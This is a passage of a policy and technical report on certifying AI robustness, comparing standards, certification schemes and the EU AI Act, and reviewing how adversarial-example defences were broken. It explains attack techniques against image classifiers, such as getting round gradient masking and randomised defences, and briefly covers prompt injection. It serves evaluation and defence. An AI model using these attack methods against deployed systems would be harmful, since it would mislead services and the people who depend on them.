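Vassilev and colleagues single out three defences against adversarial examples that have held up better than the many others proposed. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data. It makes attacks harder, but takes more computing power and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Randomised smoothing averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input. It can guarantee robustness, but only for some inputs and only against changes up to a limited size. Formal verification can also give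 guarantees, but has trouble with large models and some of the operations they use. All three involve a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it an open problem to achieve both high accuracy and strong resistance to attack.

For generative models, the advice is to plan for defences to fail. No current mitigation fully protects against prompt injection, so a designer whose model reads untrusted text should assume an attack may succeed and limit the damage, for example by giving the model fewer permissions. In European terms, this is "control" rather than "prevent". It also affects what a certificate could cover, because a system whose model can be fooled may still be acceptable if the model's permissions are tightly restricted.

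### ETSI's testing and security documents

ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems under thirteen principles covering design to disposal. Developers must test their models and systems as part of a security assessment before release, and the organisations that operate them must test again before deployment. ETSI recommends independent testers with relevant skills but does not require them. The standard specifies neither a perturbation bound nor an attack success rate, so a laboratory would still need a document such as IEEE 3129 for the details.

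ETSI TR 104 066, a technical report on security testing of AI, discusses how to generate test inputs, including adversarial ones, how to recognise a wrong output, and how to judge whether the testing was adequate. Test adequacy is also the subject of P3157, the IEEE project on vulnerability tests.

EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although it is a European standard from ETSI, a standards body that EU law recognises. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act standards, and a standard from any of the three bodies gives that presumption only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

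### The documents compared

None of the documents in the table sets a numerical threshold that a system must meet. IEEE 3129 has the most detailed attack procedure but no legal force. The law is binding but does not include a test. The entries for prEN 18282 are based partly on its table of contents.

| Document | Defines the attacker? | Fixes the test? | Sets a pass mark? | Requires a third party? | Carries legal weight? |
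|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3129 | In part: black-box access and a query limit | The order of work, but few settings | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | No | No, describes a workflow | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No, covers every change in a stated range | Three steps, with a choice of methods | No figure; the user states the requirement | No | No |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Only by a maximum perturbation | A choice of methods | The user must set one | No | No |
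| AI Act, Article 15 | Names types of attack | No | "Appropriate level" | Depends on the type of system | Yes |
| prEN 18282 | Has a clause on attacker knowledge | Has clauses on test design | Has a short clause, probably without figures | Left to the Act | Only once cited |
| prEN 18281 | No | Metrics and how to calculate them | No | Left to the Act | Only once cited |
| prEN 18229-5 | No public text | No public text | No public text | No public text | Only once cited |
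| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Yes, in detail | No | No | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Names types of threat | Requires testing, not a method | No | Recommends independent testers | Not under the AI Act |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Discusses types of attack | No, describes techniques | No | No | No |

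## Who could certify robustness, and by what steps?

A robustness certificate needs someone to set a pass mark and someone independent to decide whether a product has met it. IEEE 3129 provides for neither. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) puts the standard in a layer of assessment procedures and certification in a separate layer, which belongs to developers and auditors. IEEE already runs a certification programme for AI ethics, called CertifAIEd.

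### How a product earns the CertifAIEd mark

IEEE divides the process into four phases:

1. **Enquiry.** An IEEE Authorized Assessor meets the applicant. They identify the product, describe how it operates, and agree on the scope of the work.
2. **Ethics profiling.** They agree on which human and social values the product affects, and how strongly. The resulting risk profile determines which criteria apply.
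3. **Assessment.** The applicant collects evidence for each criterion. The assessor explains the criteria and comments on the evidence, and the applicant then writes a "Case for Ethics".
4. **Certification and mark.** An IEEE Authorized Certifier independently reviews the case, issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to a public registry.

The applicant supplies the evidence and the assessor helps to improve it, so the certifier is the main independent check. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) describes the process for an Austrian company whose software automates customs clearance. The inspection company TÜV SÜD carried out the audit and issued the certificate after about a year, and the article names no separate certifier. The City of Vienna also holds the mark, and IEEE describes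 it as the first city in the world to earn it.

A product may also carry the lesser label "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". A licensed assessor does a basic review and submits it to a registry, and the company pays $499 a year for the listing. IEEE states that such an assessment does not meet the requirements for certification. The company can upgrade for a one-time fee of $2,999, less the listing fee. Both labels use the CertifAIEd name, so a buyer could easily confuse them.

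### What the criteria cover

CertifAIEd has four sets of criteria, and an assessment may use all of them or only some. IEEE describes them as follows:

- Transparency concerns the values in a system's design and openness about the choices behind it.
- Accountability keeps people and organisations responsible for what the system does.
- Algorithmic bias concerns systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes.
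- Privacy concerns respect for the private life and public identity of individuals and groups.

Under the bias criteria in IEEE (2022), the assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5. A 3 is usually enough to pass, although particularly risky elements may need a higher score. A product that could cause injury or other harm must satisfy every criterion, while one with less impact has to satisfy fewer. Most of the evidence is documents, such as an organisation chart, a statement of the system's purpose and a plan for intervening if bias appears. The company must also define a performance threshold "on nominal tasks", meaning in normal operation, and provide test results showing that the system reached it.

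The bias criteria have seven goals and the accountability criteria, from IEEE (2022), have eight, but none of the fifteen concerns resistance to deliberate attack. The closest goal, on random and systematic errors, deals with faults and human mistakes. IEEE's short descriptions of the transparency and privacy criteria do not mention attacks either. The public specifications cover only the top level of the criteria, so the more detailed levels might include security questions. Still, a buyer cannot infer from the mark that anyone has tried to fool the product.

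Both specifications carry the notice "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", so IEEE's ethics certificate uses criteria that are not a consensus standard. IEEE has a balloted standard for robustness but no certificate for it. The ethics certification procedure could still be useful for robustness, because it already has a scoping stage, levels of risk, a separate decision and a registry.

The assessors would be harder to reuse. IEEE listed about 300 of them in July 2026, up from 167 in late 2024. Their training typically lasts four or five days and ends with an exam, after which they submit evidence of their competence. That may prepare them adequately to judge documents about ethics, but deciding whether a laboratory chose a suitable substitute model for a transfer attack takes different expertise.

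### Certifying the company instead of the model

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) covers the bodies that audit and certify such management systems.

A supplier of face recognition can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without an outside test of its model. Biometric Update's *Suprema gets ISO/IEC 42001 certification for biometric AI governance* reports that the audit of Suprema, which makes face and fingerprint readers for doors, examined whether the company has formal processes for setting AI policies, assigning responsibility, identifying risks, monitoring performance and correcting problems. Good processes may well lead a company to test its readers against attacks, but a customer cannot learn the results of those tests from the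 certificate.

Announcements can blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a model. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist report an accredited certificate for the management system behind IBM's Granite language models. In the same announcement, an IBM vice-president calls Granite "the first open model family to meet that bar". The auditors certified how IBM manages the models, so the certificate is not evidence that a Granite model resists prompt injection.

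Private certifiers also issue marks for products. The Korea Times' *APR secures dual AI certifications for beauty devices* (2026) reports that a cosmetics company has obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the AI Trust Mark of Nemko, a Norwegian certification organisation. The mark covers a single function, which recommends skin-care settings, and focuses on that function's reliability and safety. A certifier such as Nemko could add an attack test to a mark like this without waiting for a standards committee. Buyers would then need to see the test plan and the score required to pass, because no public standard would supply them.

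### An Austrian catalogue that looks inside the model

TÜV AUSTRIA, another inspection company, worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz on a certification procedure for machine learning. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) limits the procedure to low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. An image classifier that sorts parcels might qualify, but a fully autonomous robot that shares a workspace with people would not.

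The auditor examines the data and algorithms that produced the model, as well as the model's performance. The procedure should catch a common mistake, in which a developer reports a model's performance on its training data as if it were performance on new data.

Winter and colleagues consider it impossible to certify a black-box model. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs would have to try every possible input to be sure how the model behaves. Taken literally, this rules out any certificate based on IEEE 3129, whose tester also sees only these.

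The argument is sound against a certificate that guarantees correct answers for every input, but much weaker against one that states how often a service failed in a specified test. Winter and colleagues themselves accept statistical evidence of minimum performance and do not require a proof for each picture. Access to the model would still improve a robustness test, since the laboratory could run white-box attacks.

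Winter and colleagues list eleven challenges for certification that need further work. These include robustness against attacks, which the catalogue did not fully address, and differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

### Two routes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system is sold. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, providers do this assessment themselves for most of the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring. The provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration, and no third party certifies the system.

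Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place, may either assess itself or use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If no such documents exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. If the European standard on robustness is late, more providers of face recognition could therefore need an outside assessment. The list excludes systems meant only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check that unlocks a phone.

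A notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. Where necessary, it can get access to the trained model. These powers make it the closest existing equivalent to a robustness certifier with legal authority, although it too has no numerical pass mark.

AI in a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device, goes through the assessment that the law for that product requires.

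### A constructed certificate for face recognition

The following scheme is a construction with invented figures. It shows what a certificate based on IEEE 3129 would involve.

A bank lets people open accounts online. Each applicant uploads a portrait, and a clerk checks that it resembles the photograph on the applicant's identity card. A face-recognition service also compares the portrait with pictures of 500 people the bank has caught committing fraud, and returns "on the list" or "not on the list". A fraudster on the list who applies with a forged card needs the service to miss the match, but the portrait must still look right to the clerk, so making small changes to its pixels is a realistic attack.

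| Step | In this example | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the version and use | Version 4.2, for checking portraits against a list of 500 | A scoping phase in CertifAIEd; a duty in 3129 to identify the service | An explicit duty in 3129 to record the version |
| State the threat model | L-infinity bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale; 1,000 queries per portrait | A duty in 3129 to set a query limit | Values for this kind of service |
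| Choose the attacks | MI-FGSM with three named substitutes, Square Attack, HopSkipJump and one recent transfer attack | The 28 attacks named in 3129 | A compulsory core |
| Set the pass mark | Worst-case robustness of at least 90%; false alarms for at most 1% of ordinary applicants | A scoring scale in CertifAIEd, for ethics | Any figure in 3129, and an agreed body to set one |
| Test | A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 | IEEE's authorised laboratories in other fields | Stated qualifications for a 3129 tester |
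| Decide | A certification body that meets ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that already certify AI on other grounds | Training in how to judge attack tests |
| Monitor | The vendor reports successful attacks within a week | Monitoring requirements in CertifAIEd's bias criteria | Agreed grounds for suspending a robustness certificate |
| Retest | A short test after each update and a full one every year | IEEE's rules for certified children's products | A rule in 3129 for updates |

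The query limit depends on how many attempts a fraudster could realistically make. At the bank, each attempt requires a new application, and a few failures would arouse suspicion. But the vendor sells the same service to other businesses, so a fraudster could open an account with the vendor, upload a list containing only their own face, and try 1,000 versions of a portrait without the bank's knowledge. The threat model excludes disguises such as patterned glasses, because the attacks in the annex to 3129 alter digital pictures. The certificate would have to state that exclusion, since a fraudster could wear such glasses in a portrait.

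The pass mark must limit both how many fraudsters the service misses and how many ordinary applicants it wrongly flags, because a service could catch every fraudster by answering "on the list" for everyone. To measure missed fraudsters, the laboratory uses two portraits each of 10,000 volunteers. It loads one portrait of each person into the list, 500 people at a time, then attacks the other portrait. To measure wrongly flagged applicants, it tests the service on ordinary applicants who are not on any list.

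Chance also affects the decision. If the service withstands every attack on 9,040 of the 10,000 portraits, its measured robustness is 90.4%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The true figure for similar portraits could therefore be slightly below 90%. The scheme has to specify whether only the measured figure or the whole margin of error must reach the 90% pass mark. The stricter rule would require a measured score of about 90.6%.

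The bank and the vendor would probably choose different pass marks, because the bank bears the cost of the fraud that gets through, while the vendor loses sales if its product fails. An industry group or a regulator could set the pass mark after hearing from both.

IEEE has set up the laboratory part of such a scheme before, for the cybersecurity of medical devices. That programme uses a test standard (IEEE 2621), recognised laboratories and a public registry. According to IEEE (2024), the security company atsec first heard from IEEE about the programme in July 2022 and completed two pilot projects. By June 2024, several devices from the manufacturer Ascensia had passed.

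A pilot for 3129 could have several laboratories test the same fixed model under the same plan. If their scores ranged from 75% to 90%, the plan would be leaving too many settings open, and accreditation alone would not fix that. The pilot would also give laboratories practice with a standard that has little public record of use.

TÜV SÜD, Nemko and Schellman (which audited IBM) already make certification decisions about AI and could probably learn to certify robustness. IEEE is an obvious candidate to own the scheme. It could build on 3129 directly or use P8000, a project whose planned ratings include technical robustness. P8000 started from a joint specification for assessing trustworthy AI. IEEE reports that the German initiative MISSION KI has already used that specification in developing its own quality and testing standards.

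### When the model changes

The certificate covers only version 4.2, but the vendor may release a retrained version 4.3 a month later.

IEEE warns in its accountability criteria that a certification becomes progressively less effective while it is valid unless someone updates it to match changes in technology, law and practice. IEEE's October 2026 announcement, *Responsible AI for Children*, describes a stricter programme in which certified organisations must continue to demonstrate compliance as the product changes. The first certificate went to d-AI-logue, an educational platform from the Greek research centre Demokritos.

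The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, it exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and described in the original documentation. This avoids a new assessment each time a model is updated, but it works less well for robustness, because a provider can plan when and how to retrain a model without knowing which attacks will work on the result.

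Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive. The two query attacks in the example, Square Attack and HopSkipJump, could take up to 20 million calls to the service (10,000 portraits, with 1,000 queries per portrait for each attack). At one dollar per thousand calls, that comes to $20,000. Testing twelve updates a year would cost $240,000 in calls alone. A short test with 1,000 portraits would cost $2,000, so one full test and eleven short ones would cost $42,000.

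The short test catches large losses of robustness but often misses small ones. Suppose version 4.2 has a true robustness of 92%, and the rules require a full test whenever a short test's result is below 90%.

| True robustness after the update | Chance that the short test triggers a full one |
|---|---|
| 92% (no change) | About 1% |
| 89% (just below the pass mark) | About 83% |
| 82% | Almost 100% |

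A version that has fallen just below the pass mark would therefore go undetected about one time in six, until the next short test or the annual full test. The certification body could also require a full test after any change to the model's design and allow short tests for routine retraining. To enforce either rule, it would need to know when the model changes. The vendor could register a digital fingerprint of each version, which is a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file changes.

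A change of use matters as much as a change of model. Under IEEE's bias criteria, an organisation may not move a system to a new context without adapting it and revisiting all its tests and guarantees. A robustness certificate needs the same rule. If the bank's service were later used to compare faces from a station's security cameras with a police list, neither the portraits nor the threat model would fit the new use.

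### Keeping the test pictures secret

A vendor that knows the test pictures can train its model on them, which raises its score without a matching improvement on other people's faces. Keeping the pictures secret is difficult under IEEE 3129, because the tester sends every picture to the vendor's own servers. After the first test, the vendor could have copies of all 10,000 portraits and every altered version.

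The reporting rules in 3129 add to the problem, because they entitle a vendor that requests its own test to everything needed to repeat it. The scheme could avoid this by making the certification body the requester. The body would then give the vendor its scores and a sample of its failures, and keep the rest.

Using new pictures for each test would also help. A laboratory with portraits of 200,000 volunteers could run twenty full tests without using the same person twice. It would have to check that the sets were about equally difficult, for example by testing a fixed reference model on all of them. Otherwise, a vendor's score might rise or fall by several points depending on which set was used.

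The vendor might also recognise the laboratory's account and answer it with a slower, more careful model than its customers get. Testers could use ordinary customer accounts, but the vendor could still notice millions of nearly identical portraits. It would be more reliable for the laboratory to run a sealed copy of the service on its own computers, then compare the copy's answers with those of the live service on a few thousand ordinary pictures. This would also keep the test pictures from the vendor, but the vendor would have to trust the laboratory with its model.

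The rules need not be secret. Winter and colleagues divide their catalogue into requirements, which they intend to make public, and instructions for the auditor. A robustness scheme could similarly publish the types of attack, the bound, the query limit and the pass mark, but withhold the pictures and the one recent attack. Vendors would know what they had to achieve, and outsiders could judge whether the test was demanding.

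### When the applicant pays the assessor

Companies that want a certificate usually pay for the certification, so a laboratory that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one. The pressure to be lenient can be greater if the same organisation also advises or trains applicants.

CertifAIEd has some safeguards against this. An authorised certifier reviews the assessor's work, and IEEE advises partners that offer both training and assessment to keep the two separate. But roles still overlap. TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with IEEE to develop standards, training and certification programmes for AI. Its staff became the first authorised lead assessors under CertifAIEd, and the company later audited and certified Digicust. This doesn't show that the certificate was undeserved, but readers have to take the independence of the decision largely on trust.

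The EU AI Act is stricter with notified bodies, which must be independent of the provider and may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their judgement. A robustness scheme has a further reason for this rule, because a tester who tells a vendor which attack to expect makes the result less informative. In an ethics assessment, by contrast, an assessor's comments on a draft may help a small company write a better policy.

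Even honest laboratories can pass a service that falls short if the vendor can keep repeating the test. Suppose a service has a true robustness of 89.7%, slightly below the 90% pass mark. Because each test uses a different sample of portraits, the service would score 90% or more in about one test out of six. If the vendor commissioned five tests and submitted only the best result, its chance of passing would be about 60%. Under the stricter rule, which requires a measured score of about 90.6%, the chance over five tests would be less than 1%.

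The scheme could also require the vendor to register each test before it starts and count every result, including failures. The certification body could choose the laboratory and charge the same fee whatever the outcome. After issuing the certificate, it could buy access to the service as an ordinary customer and retest it without warning. The vendor would still pay for this through its fees, and competing certification bodies might still be tempted to select lenient laboratories. The accreditation body that supervises them would therefore need to compare pass rates across laboratories and investigate any with a much higher rate than the others.

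## How much does surviving a set of attacks prove?

If a laboratory attacks an image classifier on 10,000 pictures and the classifier still labels 6,000 of them correctly, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. That figure could be wrong because the laboratory drew unusually easy or hard pictures, or because it left out an attack that would have worked better. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of the first error but not of the second, which has often been much larger in published cases.

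### Sampling error and the attacks nobody tried

When a tester measures a share *p* on *n* randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 10,000, this comes to 0.0096, or about one percentage point, so the true share for similar pictures probably lies between 59% and 61%. The margin would be three points with 1,000 pictures and a tenth of a point with a million.

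Suppose that an attack the laboratory didn't try would defeat 2,000 of the 6,000 surviving pictures. The robust accuracy against someone who knows that attack is 40%, far outside the margin. Testing a million pictures would only give a more precise figure for the same weak attacks. A missing attack can only make a classifier look more robust than it is, whereas an unlucky sample can err in either direction.

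If nobody fixes the attacks in advance, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it. A picture in CIFAR-10, a research collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An L-infinity bound of 8 on the 0–255 scale lets each number take up to 17 values. That allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of one picture, and an attack that takes 1,000 steps tries only 1,000 of them.

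If one of those versions fools the classifier, the picture is not robust, and no later test can change that. If none does, either the picture is robust or the attack searched in the wrong place. The tester counts both cases in the classifier's favour. Therefore

robust accuracy against the best attacker ≤ share of pictures that survive every attack tried.

The worst-case score in IEEE 3129 is the right-hand side of this inequality, so it is an upper limit that further attacks can lower but not raise. According to Croce and colleagues, calculating the exact value is intractable in general, even for a network with a single layer. A mathematical proof can give a lower limit, which attacks cannot do.

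### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The gap between the upper limit and the true value depends on the quality of the attacks. Two well-known studies measured this gap for defences, which are changes to a model or its training meant to make attacks harder.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness to white-box attackers without mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under its developers' own threat model, so they could not succeed by changing inputs more than that model allowed. They defeated six defences completely and one partly. The remaining two both used adversarial training.

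Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with such a test, compared with about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then selected thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, all from ICLR and two other leading conferences, and got past every one (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). The table shows some results from both studies, all on CIFAR-10 except those for random resizing, which its developers tested on ImageNet. The bounds are L-infinity distances on the 0–255 scale.

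| Defence | How it works | Bound | Developers' figure | After a better attack | Tested again by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 8 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads each picture at random | 8 | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the picture with a generative model first | 8 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
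| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network | 8 | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different tasks | 8 | 57% | Under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ from one another | About 2.6 | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separate detector for each class | 8 | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

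The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result does not show that every defence of the period was weak. But Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they selected, including those that kept some of their accuracy. They also sent their findings to the developers, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

These are old results on research models, and a product on sale in 2026 may be better or worse. They are still relevant to certification because the developers tested their own models first, in most cases with an adaptive attack, and outsiders tested them afterward. The overestimates in the table came from the developers' own tests, and IEEE 3129 also allows a provider to test its own service.

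Tramèr and colleagues used known tools and found that their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. The ensemble diversity defence shows how much the result depends on the attack's settings. Its developers had used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the picture in many small steps and keeps it within the bound, but had stopped after ten steps. Tripling the size of the steps lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times on each picture lowered it to 7%. Adding a different type of attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero.

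The many attacks the developers listed in their paper include PGD, the Basic Iteration Method and a variant with momentum. These three are so similar that a defence that stops one will probably stop the others, and all three are also in the annex to 3129. A report that a service withstood three attacks may therefore provide little more evidence than a report that it withstood one.

A laboratory looking for weaknesses will usually learn more from a stronger attack on fewer pictures. With ten million queries, it can make 1,000 attempts on each of 10,000 pictures or 10,000 attempts on each of 1,000 pictures. The second plan widens the margin of error from one point to three, but in the ensemble case a more thorough search moved the result by 48 points.

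In 2025, researchers found the same problem in language models. Defences that had done well in their developers' tests failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Gradient masking and how adaptive attacks expose it

Most of the failed defences in the 2018 study had the same flaw, gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient when it makes it useless to a white-box attacker without removing the images that fool the model. The attack then stops finding those images, and the developer wrongly concludes that they are gone.

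Thermometer encoding is an example. Its ten-level version turns a pixel value of 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, into 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the digits unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. Just above 0.7, the seventh digit jumps to 1. Athalye and colleagues ran the model as usual to get its answers but calculated the gradient as if each digit rose smoothly from 0 to 1. The developers had measured 50% accuracy for the encoding without adversarial training, and this attack reduced it to zero.

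Randomness also hides the gradient. If the service resizes each picture at random, a gradient calculated for one size may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings and looked for a change to the picture that worked for most of them. They defeated random resizing completely, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. The defense's developers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as computationally impossible.

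The k-winners-take-all defense was designed to hide the gradient. It sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero, so a tiny change to the picture makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture, which smoothed out the jumps and showed the general direction in which an attacker should change the picture.

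Each of these attacks began with someone studying how the defence worked. Athalye and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete and limited only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate such attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed at a weak point, built an attack on it, and revised the guess when the attack failed.

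A tester can at least look for signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger bound does not produce more errors.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change anything.

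The paper on the error-correcting defence overlooked the last of these. It reported nearly 40% accuracy under a bound of half the full brightness range. That figure showed that the attack was broken, because an attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, and no classifier could then score above 10% on ten equally common classes.

Under IEEE 3129 the tester has no access to the service's gradient, so masking it does not stop the attacks in the same way. Randomness is a bigger problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that query attacks do poorly against randomised defences, because the attacker cannot easily tell whether the altered picture or chance changed the score. A service that resizes pictures at random could do well under 3129 for this reason alone. The tester could send the same picture twenty times to see whether the scores vary, then average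 several answers at each step, though this would use up the query limit sooner.

The check with a large bound also works through an API. If some pictures survive Square Attack with a bound of 128, the tester should suspect a problem with the attack. Comparing one-step and many-step attacks is less useful here, because a many-step transfer attack often overfits the substitute model. Mao and colleagues found one-step attacks stronger on the commercial services they tested, but this doesn't necessarily mean that those services masked their gradients.

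A test that uses only transfer attacks proves the least. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that even the best transfer attacks typically succeeded less than half the time, so they could rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or lower. The results for GRA showed that newer transfer attacks are stronger, but the annex to 3129 predates them.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because developers kept choosing weak settings, researchers built a standard test that leaves them little to choose. AutoAttack runs four attacks one after another:

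1. PGD with automatic step sizes, which maximises the usual training loss.
2. The same attack with a different loss, which still works when the model's scores are unusually large or small.
3. Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which needs only the model's scores.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the previous ones, so the final figure is a worst-case score. The first three attacks need the model's weights. A laboratory that tests through an API could run only Square Attack directly on the service and would have to run the others on a substitute model.

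Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack for RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. They run it themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures, and fix the L-infinity bound at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models that give random answers, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every picture. Such designs tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model much more robust. If Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, AutoAttack displays a warning that the result may be unreliable.

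In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255. The best robust accuracy in the 2018 study, at nearly the same bound, was 47%. That is real progress, but the leading model still gets more than a quarter of these small images wrong under attack, and its robust accuracy is also an upper limit.

The second entry shows why the limit matters. It adds an operation to the leading model, which raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to that operation brought the score down to 73.10%. A buyer who had seen only the AutoAttack scores would have wrongly thought the modified model was 1.6 points better.

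### What happens to a fixed list of attacks

A list of attacks in a published standard goes out of date faster than AutoAttack does, because a committee needs years to change the list. Vassilev and colleagues describe the spectrum of effective attacks as wide and rapidly evolving. If a service were tested in 2030 with only the attacks listed in the annex to IEEE 3129, every attack would be at least nine years old.

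Developers can also train against a public list of attacks. If those attacks are weak, this may raise the test score but produce a less robust model, as happened with the thermometer encoding defence. Its developers wrote a special attack for their encoding, trained the model on pictures from that attack, and then measured 80% accuracy against it. Under the stronger attack by Athalye and colleagues, accuracy was 30%, well below the 47% of ordinary adversarial training without the encoding. An honest vendor could make the same mistake, since training on the known attacks is a natural way to prepare for a test.

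Croce and colleagues worried about the same effect in their own ranking, so they accept results from adaptive attacks by outsiders and show each model's lowest known score next to its AutoAttack score.

Fixed tests are still useful because failing one is conclusive, even though passing one is not. If an altered picture fools the service, anyone can confirm it by sending the picture again. Many systems do fail. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 94.78% accuracy on clean pictures scores 0.00% under AutoAttack, and an early version of the RobustBench table included four published defences that scored below 2%. A certification body that ran only this test would have rejected them.

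Fixed tests are also quicker to run, and their results are easier to compare. The maintainers of RobustBench point out that adaptive evaluations take a great deal of time and "cannot be standardized". Fixed tests can still expose large overestimates. For one version of the k-winners-take-all defense, the developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, a fixed test, and to 7.4% under Square Attack with thirty starting points per picture instead of one. AutoAttack therefore removed three-quarters of the known overestimate without being adapted to the defense.

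The reply supports using a fixed test as a first step, but it is a weaker argument for issuing a certificate, because the buyer wants to know what happens when somebody studies the product in order to attack it. Comparisons can also mislead if the attacks come close to measuring one model's true robustness but not another's. RobustBench reduces this risk by excluding designs that standard attacks handle badly, but a certification body would probably have to accept commercial services with such designs, including those that contain random steps or compress images before classifying them. Tekeste and colleagues recommend using both strong adaptive attacks and standard test suites. The two would work well in sequence, with every applicant taking the fixed test and specialists then attacking the products that pass.

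### Requiring an adaptive attack

A standard requiring testers to carry out an adaptive attack would achieve little on its own, because most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had already been tested with one. Some of the developers had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

A stricter rule could specify how the testing is done instead of the result the model must achieve. The vendor would describe every step from input image to output, including any filters and random elements. Outside specialists would get access to the model and a minimum number of working days to test it. Their report would list the weak points they suspected, the attacks they built and the warning signs they checked. Another specialist could then judge whether they had overlooked something obvious.

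Two teams would still get different results, since the search depends on skill, but this matters less because successful attacks are easy to reproduce. If one team lowers the score to 45% and the other only to 60%, the first can hand over its altered pictures, and the vendor or the certification body can confirm the lower score in an afternoon. Nobody can verify the second team's result in this way, because it rests on a failure to find stronger attacks.

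Adaptive attacks would be harder to accept as a requirement, since each test could take several weeks of specialist work. It would make more sense to require them only for products likely to face an attacker.

### Secret and rotating tests

A certification body could keep part of its attack list secret, use that part for a year, and then publish and replace it. Publication would let outsiders judge whether the secret attacks had been demanding.

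Scores from different years would no longer be comparable, but keeping the public part unchanged would solve this. The gap between scores on the public and secret parts would also be informative. Suppose a service keeps 85% of its answers correct against the public attacks but only 40% against the secret ones, while similar services score 70% on the public attacks and 60% on the secret ones. The first service's vendor has probably trained its model on the public attacks, and a test without the secret part would have ranked that service highest.

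Attacks, like test pictures, are hard to keep secret when the service runs on the vendor's own servers. A secret test can prevent vendors from preparing for known attacks, but it gives no more protection than a public test of the same strength against attacks the certification body has not thought of.

### Rating the effort of an attack

Conventional security evaluators have long dealt with products that nobody can prove secure. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as smart cards, they estimate the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that an attack requires. They then report how strong an attacker the product resisted, without claiming that no attack exists.

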